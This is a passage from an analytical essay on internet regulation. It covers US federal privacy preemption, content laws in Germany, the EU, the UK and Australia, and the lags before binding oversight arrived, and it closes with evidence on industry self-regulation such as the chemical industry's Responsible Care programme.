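House Republicans wrote the third bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats and introduced it on 22 April 2026. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* notes that the bill allows no private lawsuits and would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. That wording is very broad. In 1992 the Supreme Court relied on similar words in an airline law to stop states from policing misleading fare advertisements. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, told a hearing in June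 that the bill would end Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step and would invalidate state breach-notice laws.

Supporters think the bill reflects what states have already agreed on. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls it a "strong foundation" in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) and argues that the exceptions in the two earlier bills defeated the purpose of preemption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It* that the bill falls below even the weakest state laws. Kerry's description of the bill as close to "the lowest common denominator" seems fairer, since its main rights match those in many states.

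The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026) argues that neither party can pass a privacy law alone, even with a majority.

### When Congress overrides the states

Congress overrode California's spam law quickly because marketers faced a fixed deadline and the threat of private lawsuits, and Republicans and Democrats could accept the same weaker rule. The Senate had approved its version 97–0. The state law had not yet taken effect and no Californian had won anything under it, so few people had a right to defend. That December, Congress similarly acted before another new California law took effect, one on how banks share customer data with their affiliates. It made permanent an expiring federal override, which later blocked part of that law.

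California's privacy act was signed in 2018 and took effect 18 months later. Many companies spent that time lobbying for a federal law to replace it, but the deadline was not enough to get one passed, because the parties disagreed about private lawsuits and how strict the national rule should be. After the California law took effect, voters strengthened it, and the state's politicians had a law to protect. Kerry expects each new state law to make a federal replacement harder to pass, because more members of Congress would have to vote to reduce their own constituents' rights.

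As more states pass laws, companies also have a stronger reason to seek a federal override, so delay does not help only the states. A compromise is possible, since Colorado's attorney general, who championed one of the strictest state laws, was willing to support preemption if the federal standard was at least as strong. Congress has not offered such a standard since 2024.

State breach-notice laws lasted because Congress faced little pressure from customers or industry to replace them. The duty to notify was popular and cost companies fairly little until they had a breach, and the laws were similar enough for companies to live with.

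These few cases suggest that Congress will override a state law only if the parties already agree on a substitute, and is most likely to do so before the law takes effect. They don't suggest that state action usually leads to a stronger national law. In Europe, strict national laws did lead to a stronger common law, partly because countries that had them could block data from going to countries that didn't. California has no similar power over Texas, and most of the pressure on Congress has come from companies that want fewer rules.

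### Does a patchwork hurt small firms?

Ashli Watts, who leads the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the June hearing that small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements, according to Prokerala's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). A 2019 assessment for California's attorney general estimated that a firm with fewer than 20 employees might spend about $50,000 to start complying with the state's act. ITIF estimated in 2022 that separate laws in all 50 states could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small ones.

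The $50,000 figure is good evidence that a privacy law can be expensive for a small company, but it is the cost of one law, and a national law would have start-up costs too. The trillion-dollar figure comes closer to measuring the cost of the patchwork, but it depends on every state passing a law and on how much each additional law costs a company that already complies with several. That additional cost should be fairly low for the 19 states that share a template, and higher for California or Maryland.

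Most state laws also exempt small firms. Virginia's generally applies only to companies that handle data on at least 100,000 residents a year, or on 25,000 if they earn most of their revenue from selling data. California's original threshold was lower, at 50,000 people, households or devices, which a website could reach with 137 new visitors a day. In 2020, voters raised it to 100,000 people or households and removed devices from the count. The objection had merit in California, and the state dealt with it without help from Congress.

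The SECURE Data Act would exempt more companies. It would apply to those that handle data on more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, or that handle data on 100,000 people and earn a quarter of their revenue from selling it, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act*. A firm with customers in many states could stay below Virginia's threshold in each and still exceed 200,000 people nationally, but that test also requires $25 million in revenue. Most small firms would therefore get relief from the exemption rather than from having a single national rule. A single rule would most help companies large enough to be covered by many state laws, and these companies can also best afford lawyers.

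## How did platform content rules move from voluntary codes to law?

For two decades after the Supreme Court struck down Congress's 1996 ban on indecent material, companies and industry bodies wrote most of the rules on what people could post online. Germany passed a law for social networks in 2017, the European Union passed a much broader one in 2022, and Britain passed its own in 2023. The United States has regulated only a few narrow kinds of material, mainly because of its Constitution.

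### The indecency ban

The 1996 ban set a prison term of up to two years for knowingly sending "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or for displaying "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. Minors can see almost anything on an open website, so the ban covered much of what adults said to each other.

In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the government compared the internet to radio, where the Supreme Court had let officials punish a station for broadcasting swear words in the afternoon. Justice John Paul Stevens rejected the comparison. The government had long licensed broadcasters because frequencies were scarce, and listeners could come across an offensive programme by turning a dial. Online, anybody could publish, and users seldom found sexual material by accident. The Court therefore gave online speech the same strong protection as print.

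The ban failed that standard. Congress had defined neither "indecent" nor "patently offensive", so people might avoid discussing safe sex or prison rape for fear of prosecution. A website could defend itself by checking visitors' ages, for example with a credit card, but Stevens found that most non-commercial publishers could not afford to. Parents could also use filtering software, which would protect children without silencing adults. The Court left in place only the ban on obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. Its reasoning about age checks depended on the technology of the time, and the Court revisited the issue in 2025.

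### Hotlines, codes and a private court

In August 1996 the Metropolitan Police sent internet providers a list of about 130 discussion groups that it believed carried child sexual abuse images, and hinted at prosecution. Within months the industry responded by setting up what became the Internet Watch Foundation, Britain's best-known voluntary scheme. The foundation takes reports from the public through a hotline, checks them against British law and asks hosts to remove illegal images. By the foundation's count, Britain hosted 18 per cent of the known material in 1996 and has hosted less than 1 per cent since 2003.

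Much of that material moved abroad rather than disappearing, but the result is still impressive for a voluntary body. The conditions were unusual, though, because such images are illegal almost everywhere and fairly easy to recognise, and a provider that ignored a report risked prosecution.

For most other material, companies wrote their own rulebooks. Facebook did not publish the detailed guidelines that its moderators used until April 2018.

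European officials tried to add outside pressure. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most valid complaints about illegal hate speech within 24 hours, and to remove posts where necessary. To test compliance, campaign groups and public bodies across the EU spent several weeks reporting posts they considered illegal and recording how the companies responded.

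| Results published | Posts reported | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 2,575 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 2,982 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 4,392 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 4,364 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 3,634 | 64% | 64% |

These figures measure how companies responded to organisations that were skilled at reporting hate speech. They do not measure how much hate speech went unreported or whether the removed posts were illegal, and new companies joined during the period. Even so, the pattern is fairly clear. The companies improved fastest in 2017, when Germany was passing a law with heavy fines and the Commission was hinting at one of its own. They later slowed down again, and the Commission had no penalty to impose.

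Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a second code, on disinformation, in 2018. Two years later the Commission found that signatories applied it inconsistently and shared too little data for anyone to check their work. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code in May 2023.

Meta built the most elaborate institution of the period, the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that it pays for through a trust. The board began taking appeals in October 2020. Meta promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised the board for copying a court, reviewing single decisions after the fact, when the important choices are about how the whole system works.

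In *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon* (2023), Minow and Minow accepted much of Douek's criticism but still wanted more self-regulation, because companies know their own products and Congress was unlikely to act. They cited a survey in which 47 per cent of Americans preferred independent boards to review moderation decisions, against 18 per cent for the companies and 5 per cent for the federal government. Their prediction about Congress was mostly right. But their main model, the body that licenses American securities dealers, works under a federal regulator that can review its disciplinary decisions, so it supports the case for co-regulation. Meta's Oversight Board has no such regulator, and in January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in a way the board later called hasty.

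### Germany sets a deadline

Germany's justice minister, Heiko Maas, also started with a voluntary agreement. In December 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised him they would review most complaints within a day. In September 2016 he published a test in which Facebook had deleted 46 per cent of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, YouTube 10 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent. In a second test a few months later, YouTube reached 90 per cent, but Facebook fell to 39 per cent and Twitter stayed at 1 per cent.

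Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) on 30 June 2017, after an enactment lag of nine months. Social networks with more than two million users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days. The law applied to about twenty existing speech offences, including incitement to hatred, threats and insult, and created no new ones. The Federal Office of Justice could fine a company up to €50 million for repeated failures in its complaints system, but not for one wrong decision.

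Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for undercounting complaints in its public report under the NetzDG, the German law on illegal online content. Facebook had put the NetzDG complaint form where few users found it and left complaints made through its ordinary reporting button out of the report. Germany repealed most of the law in 2024, when EU rules replaced it.

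### The European and British laws

In December 2020, three months after criticising the disinformation code, the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), partly to stop member states from each passing their own version of NetzDG. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022. Hosts kept the conditional protection from liability that the E-Commerce Directive had given them, but platforms must now explain removals to users and hear their appeals.

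The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on services that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population visit each month. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, open their data to researchers, submit to audits and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission enforces these duties with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, while national regulators supervise smaller services. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando have both lost court challenges to their inclusion on the list of the largest services, and both have appealed. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine.

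The Commission brought the two voluntary codes into the legal framework in 2025. A large platform can still decline to sign, but it has to show that it manages the same risks another way.

Britain took longer to legislate. Its government concluded in April 2019 that voluntary efforts had not gone far enough, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act four and a half years later. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm, did much to build support for the Act. In 2022 a coroner found that this material had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way.

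Services must assess the risk that users will meet illegal content, remove it when they learn of it, and protect children from some lawful material. Pornography sites must use effective age checks. The communications regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ministers dropped a duty concerning material that was lawful but harmful to adults after critics, many in their own party, called it censorship.

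### From posts to systems

Under NetzDG, officials asked whether a company dealt properly with complaints about posts. The DSA regulates an earlier stage, at which a company decides how its service will work:

1. Each year the company identifies the risks that its design and its users create. These include illegal content, harm to minors and damage to elections or public debate.
2. It takes reasonable steps to reduce them, such as changing its recommendation algorithm or hiring more reviewers.
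3. An independent auditor checks its compliance at least once a year. EU audit rules on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, require a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the auditor has missed no misstatements.
4. The Commission can demand documents and fine the company for a poor assessment, without first ruling on any particular post.

For example, the European Commission faulted Temu, a Chinese shopping site, for basing its risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own site (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child. Temu had also failed to consider how its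 recommendations and paid influencers might spread such products.

This approach answers much of Douek's criticism and keeps officials out of millions of small decisions about speech. But it depends on whether anyone can measure the risk. An inspector can test a charger by plugging it in, but nobody has an equivalent test for "negative effects on civic discourse", another risk companies must assess. On subjects like that, a company can write a long report that proves very little, and a regulator can easily object for political reasons.

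### Fines in Brussels and London

The Commission imposed its first DSA fine just over three years after the Act's adoption, whereas the first GDPR fine above €100 million came more than five years after that law's adoption. Central enforcement probably explains part of the difference, since the Commission could act itself, while many GDPR cases against large technology companies depended on Ireland's regulator.

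| Company | Case opened | Fine | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading "verified" badges, and poor access to advertising and research data |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Inadequate assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products |

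None of these fines punished a company for leaving up a political post. In *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, Bellissens (2026) describes the first breach as a misleading blue checkmark, much like an ordinary consumer-protection case. American officials treated the matter as censorship anyway. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Act, from entering the United States.

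AliExpress called its fine disproportionate (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). In June 2025, the Commission had already accepted the company's binding promises to improve its systems, and the fine was for its conduct before then. Temu also disputed its fine, but by October the EU had backed the company's plan to fix the problems (Euronews, 2026, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*).

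Social media cases have moved more slowly. In November the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Meta avoided a decision on its complaint handling by offering commitments, which the Commission accepted on 30 November, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

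Three days later, the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said the risk had stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. If that is right, four rounds of reports and audits did not fix a known problem, and it took an investigation to press Meta on it. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

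Ofcom has imposed more fines but collected very little. By October 2026 it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, according to a letter to a House of Lords committee, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom first targeted small, risky services, most of them abroad and some set up to be hard to find. It expects large companies to pay.

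A site may comply with the law even if it hasn't paid its fine. Ofcom (2026) reports that one pornography provider introduced age checks as the regulator fined it £730,000. Other providers block British visitors. If a site is still breaking the rules, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms or internet providers to cut it off, the kind of local pressure Goldsmith described in 1998. It cannot seek such an order merely because a company refuses to pay a fine, and it has suggested that Parliament change this.

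### Australia's account ban

In November 2024, Australia's Parliament passed a law that requires major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. It passed about a week after the government introduced the bill and took effect in December 2025. Children and parents face no penalty, but a platform that systematically fails to take those steps can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and the government plans to double that maximum.

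Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the online safety regulator's first data, which compare December with the following March. The share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

A smaller study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, described in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), supports the same conclusion. More than 85 per cent of under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Around 15 to 19 per cent of the adolescents reported using a fake account. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, often just a question about their age. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among younger children.

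Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year (iTnews, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*). But a child can lose an account and open another, so this is poor evidence of how many stopped using the apps. The government compares the ban to a minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). That is a fair reply to anyone who expected full compliance, but a drinking age relies on shops that check identity cards, and at the end of July the regulator was still investigating whether five large platforms had done anything comparable.

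Three months is too short to judge effects on health or sleep. The early results mainly show that getting age checks to work can take longer than passing a ban. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have begun work on similar laws without waiting for longer-term results.

### Why the United States diverged

Marsden notes in *The Regulated End of Internet Law* that European lawmakers faced fewer restrictions because they had no equivalent of an active Supreme Court. Recent American cases have widened this difference in some areas and narrowed it in others.

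In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent Florida's and Texas's content moderation laws back to lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Texas could not force platforms to carry posts to correct what the state saw as political bias. Florida and Texas wanted platforms to remove less, while European governments usually want them to remove more. The principle applies to both kinds of rule, so an American regulator who fined a platform for failing to reduce lawful but harmful political speech would probably lose in court. That helps explain why the most detailed American rules on teenagers' use of Instagram come from a settlement.

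In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for six justices that states may keep such material from children, and that adults can still see it once they prove their age. He therefore applied a more lenient test than Justice John Paul Stevens had in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Justice Elena Kagan dissented because she thought the law burdened adults' speech enough to require the stricter test.

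The ruling does not clearly extend to social media, where most posts are lawful for everyone. Two months later the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks for social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Congress has acted where the category of material is narrow and the victim is easy to identify. The Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The FTC enforces that duty. It gives victims roughly the same right to have material removed that copyright owners got in 1998 and that Kenneth Zeran never had. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and its lead sponsor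 in the Senate was Ted Cruz, who otherwise favors light regulation.

### Do these laws remove too much?

Critics of all these laws share Wilkinson's worry in *Zeran* that companies will delete lawful speech to be safe.

In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27 per cent of the posts reported under Germany's NetzDG, and Twitter about 11 per cent, so these early figures don't show companies deleting everything reported to them. But the percentages don't measure how many removals were mistakes, and companies first checked posts against their own worldwide rules, which often prohibit more than German law does.

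A 2024 study by the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Depending on the sample, between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent were legal, with the highest shares in Germany. This is good evidence that a great deal of lawful speech disappears online, but weaker evidence against NetzDG, because companies also delete spam, page owners and commenters delete comments themselves, and the study had no comparison from before the law.

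American copyright law offers a longer record. A 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of a sample of automated takedown requests were questionable. In about 4 per cent of the requests, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. A system that removes material quickly after a complaint will therefore produce many bad complaints, even when senders risk a perjury charge for some false statements.

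This evidence suggests that the details of a complaints procedure matter a lot. Under the DSA, users can appeal a removal free of charge, and platforms must suspend people who keep sending baseless complaints. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard. It sets a short deadline, provides no counter-notice, and protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. That may be reasonable for intimate images, where a day's delay can do lasting harm, but it would be a bad model for defamation or political speech.

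Auditing a company's systems puts less pressure on it to delete any single post, but the paperwork can be too much for small sites. A British forum for hamster owners closed in March 2025 because its operators felt unable to meet the Online Safety Act's requirements. CADE's *Ofcom outlines broader enforcement priorities under UK Online Safety Act* reports that the Act covers more than 100,000 services. The EU avoided much of this problem by requiring its risk assessments and audits only for the largest platforms.

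## Which mechanisms produced binding oversight, and how long did they take?

Germany passed a content law within nine months of officials losing faith in voluntary measures, while Britain took four and a half years. Other fields of internet law vary even more, and the table compares nine of them. Enactment lag is the time from when officials first find that voluntary measures fall short to when a binding rule is enacted. Enforcement lag is the further time until a large penalty or order. A penalty counts as large if it reaches 100 million dollars, euros or pounds, and an order counts if it closes a service or changes its basic operation. Lags are in years, counted from month to month, and unfinished cases are counted up to December 2026.

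| Field | First official finding | Binding rule | Enactment lag | First large penalty or order | Enforcement lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright takedown | July 1997, White House Framework | October 1998, Digital Millennium Copyright Act | 1.3 | March 2001, order against Napster | 2.4 |
| US children's privacy | June 1998, FTC report | October 1998, COPPA | 0.3 | September 2019, Google and YouTube, $170 million | 20.9 |
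| US general privacy | June 1998, same report | None | At least 28.5 | No law to enforce | – |
| EU privacy | January 2012, Commission proposal | April 2016, GDPR | 4.3 | July 2021, Amazon, €746 million | 5.3 |
| German content law | September 2016, justice minister's test | June 2017, NetzDG | 0.8 | None before repeal in May 2024 | At least 6.9 |
| EU content law | September 2020, review of disinformation code | October 2022, DSA | 2.1 | December 2025, X, €120 million | 3.2 |
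| UK content law | April 2019, government's conclusion | October 2023, Online Safety Act | 4.5 | None yet | At least 3.2 |
| US sex trafficking | January 2017, Senate investigation of Backpage | April 2018, FOSTA | 1.3 | June 2020, seizure of CityXGuide | 2.2 |
| US design claims | November 2021, states investigate Instagram | August 2026, Meta's consent order | 4.8 | Same order, at least $12.2 billion | 0 |

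Napster, a music-sharing service, had claimed protection under the Copyright Act before a federal court ordered it to block copyrighted songs. The owner of CityXGuide, a site that carried escort advertisements, was one of the few people prosecutors have charged under FOSTA's new offence.

### Where the clock starts

Some of the start dates fit the definition well, because the FTC, Germany's justice minister and the British government had each examined voluntary efforts and found them inadequate. The Commission's 2020 review fits nearly as well, although the DSA covers more than disinformation.

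The other rows need a substitute starting point. No official had tested voluntary measures against online piracy, so the copyright row starts when the White House asked for legal recourse against it. The European privacy row uses the failure, by 2012, of a law, the 1995 directive. Senate investigators studied only one company, Backpage, and the attorneys general who opened the Instagram investigation had a suspicion rather than a finding. Meta's consent order is both the rule and the penalty, so that row has an enforcement lag of zero. A lawyer could reasonably date the rule from *Lemmon v. Snap* in 2021 instead, which would make the lag before the large payment about five years.

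Moving the start date by a year or two can reorder the fast cases but makes little difference to the slowest one. If the copyright count starts in November 1995, when the Netcom ruling held that an access provider might have to pay for its users' piracy, the enactment lag more than doubles, from 1.3 to 2.9 years. Copyright then moves from one of the quickest fields to the middle of the table. If the count for general American privacy starts in May 2000, when a majority of the FTC first asked Congress for a law covering every consumer website, the lag falls from 28.5 to 26.6 years and is still by far the longest.

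### Counting the unfinished cases

Congress has not passed a general privacy law and may pass one next year or never. The lag is therefore at least 28.5 years, or 26 if the clock starts in 2000. Statisticians call such a case right-censored because observation stops before the event occurs. Leaving it out would remove the longest wait in the table and make legislatures look quicker than they are.

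The eight completed enactment lags average 2.4 years. Including general US privacy, where the lag is at least 28.5 years, raises the average to 5.3 years, and it will keep rising until Congress acts. The median changes less, from 1.7 to 2.1 years. Two years after the official finding, five of the nine fields still had no binding rule. After five years, only general US privacy lacked one.

Enforcement lags are harder to estimate because observation of some cases ends early. The British law has had only 3.2 years to lead to a large penalty, and Germany repealed its law after 6.9 years. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes each case for as long as it was observable. At each penalty, one divides the number of observed laws still without a penalty by the number under observation just before, then multiplies the running share of laws without a penalty by the result. The estimate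 covers seven cases, because general US privacy has no law to enforce and Meta's order has no separate enforcement stage.

| Years after the law | Event | Laws under observation just before | Estimated share still without a large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | FOSTA: site seized | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 2.4 | Copyright: Napster order | 6 | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| 3.2 | DSA: X fined | 5 | 71% × 4/5 = 57% |
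| 3.2 | UK record ends | 4 | 57% |
| 5.3 | GDPR: Amazon fined | 3 | 57% × 2/3 = 38% |
| 6.9 | German law repealed | 2 | 38% |
| 20.9 | COPPA: Google and YouTube fined | 1 | 0% |

The estimated median is 5.3 years, when the share first falls below half. Using only the five finished cases would give 3.2 years.

The estimate is very sensitive to which events count. If the seizure of CityXGuide is too small to count, FOSTA becomes another unfinished case and the median rises to 20.9 years, based entirely on COPPA. Counting Germany's €2 million fine against Facebook would instead lower the median to 3.2 years. The German law also capped fines at €50 million, so no German regulator could have reached the threshold however long the law had lasted.

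A larger problem is that the cases are not a random sample. Most are in the table because they ended in legislation, while fields where voluntary rules worked well enough, such as technical standards, never produced an official finding of failure. The cases are also not independent, since the Commission proposed the DSA partly because Germany had already acted, and several rows involve the same few companies. In these cases, a binding rule often followed within five years of an official finding and a large penalty could take much longer, but the numbers can't support a forecast for a new field.

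### Ranking the mechanisms

Six mechanisms recur in these histories. Ranked roughly from most to least reliable at producing a costly rule within a few years, they are an organised industry that had been harmed, a scandal, an existing agency's general powers, private lawsuits, a jurisdiction that acted first, and disclosed internal documents. Most cases involved several at once, so the ranking is a judgment rather than a measurement.

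Copyright owners did best because they had so much bargaining power. They won an order against Napster less than four years after the White House's request. Organised industries can also benefit from weaker rules, as marketers did when Congress overrode California's spam law within three months.

Scandals can produce binding oversight just as quickly, but only if a legal instrument is ready. Facebook's $5 billion penalty came 16 months after newspapers exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair, because an FTC order was already in place. Congress passed no general privacy law in response to the same scandal. After the ChoicePoint scandal, other states could copy California's breach-notice law. After Molly Russell's death, British legislators had to work out their rules from scratch, which took years. Scandals also look more powerful in hindsight than they are, since people tend to forget the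 ones that changed nothing.

An agency with general powers can act without waiting for a legislature. The FTC brought its case against GeoCities two months after finding that privacy self-regulation was failing. But such powers are limited, and another 21 years passed before the FTC penalized Facebook.

Private lawsuits have the most uneven record. Max Schrems brought down the Safe Harbor agreement 28 months after filing a complaint with a regulator. Americans injured by online services lost nearly all their cases for two decades after *Zeran*, until judges began to accept design claims. Individual suits then put pressure on Meta, but the states got the largest payment and the detailed terms.

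California's breach-notice law is the best example of one jurisdiction leading the rest, but the last states still took 15 and a half years to follow. Congress can also override a state that acts first, as it did on spam.

Internal documents come last because they seldom prompt action. Someone usually needs the power to demand them first, as the Senate had with Backpage and the states had with Meta. They mainly affect how much a company has to pay, as in New Mexico's case against Facebook. Leaked documents are the exception. The states began investigating Instagram two months after *The Wall Street Journal* published the company's own research on teenagers.

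### When does self-regulation work?

A table that covers only fields where officials lost patience with voluntary rules can't show how often such rules succeed. The best evidence on that comes from the American chemical industry, where researchers can measure results at each plant.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association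 had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants were required to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that figure. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

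Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known ones. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large cuts while doing no better than non-members. King and Lenox think membership could act as a smoke screen that makes careless companies look careful.

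One weakness of their comparison is that companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed.

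With this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent, about as much as the industry normally cuts in four years. The size of that effect is doubtful, since some calculations in the draft showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent and others showed no effect. But none of these results suggests that the programme made the average member cleaner.

The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar data and found that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one company did less harm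 to others in the industry after the programme began.

The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense because an explosion is public and costs both the company that caused it and its competitors, while a slow release of chemicals may cost the company nothing if few people look up the figures. Voluntary rules should therefore work best against harms that are visible and expensive to the company. Many of the harms in the earlier sections, such as the quiet sharing of personal data, are more like the slow release.

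King and Lenox recommend outside checks, as do Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. The chemical industry made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. This doesn't rule out an effect on pollution, where the original programme had done worst, but it is a reason not to treat an auditor's certificate as proof of safety.

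Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and researchers generally credit it with making the plants safer. The institute had few members, they ran similar businesses, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies that ignored Responsible Care, their industry's voluntary safety program, faced no comparable penalty.

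Trade associations may be unable to make that threat, because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Minow and Minow recall that in the early 1960s the federal government forbade American broadcasters' plan to cap advertisements per hour because it considered the plan anticompetitive. Companies that want strict common rules may need a public authority to permit the rules as well as penalize violations, which is an argument for co-regulation.

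### What the threat of a law does

Companies usually regulate themselves when they expect worse consequences if they don't. Nash found that American trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought unsafe. Loke examined six cases in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, including the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Voluntary action was more likely when the danger was obvious, the field was small and governments seemed ready to intervene. Six cases, several of them from biology, are thin evidence, but they are consistent with the research on the chemical industry.

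*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how the threat of legislation can lead companies to regulate themselves. People who want a law have to spend money on informing themselves, organising and lobbying, so a company can make a voluntary improvement just large enough that campaigning no longer seems worth the expense. The company has to offer more if its critics can organise cheaply, and need not offer anything if they can hardly organise at all.

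Their data on toxic chemicals fit this account. Releases were lower relative to industrial output in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, though these states differ from others in many ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Applied to the internet, the theory implies that victims who are hard to organise, like Kenneth Zeran, will tend to get the weakest voluntary protection as well as the weakest laws.

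In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) draw lessons for online companies from older industries, including films, video games, broadcasting and airline booking systems. Hollywood studios adopted a strict code in 1930, after Congress considered censorship and state legislators proposed more than 100 bills. The studios enforced it loosely until a Catholic organisation threatened boycotts. The article concludes that self-regulation combined with a credible threat of government action may work better than government action alone.

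Cusumano and colleagues call their sample small and exploratory. All the older industries they chose faced a threat of further regulation, so the sample offers no comparison with an industry that didn't. The industries also had several competitors of similar standing and no dominant firm that could ignore the others. Social media fits that description less well. When Twitter left the European disinformation code in 2023, the other signatories had no way to stop it.

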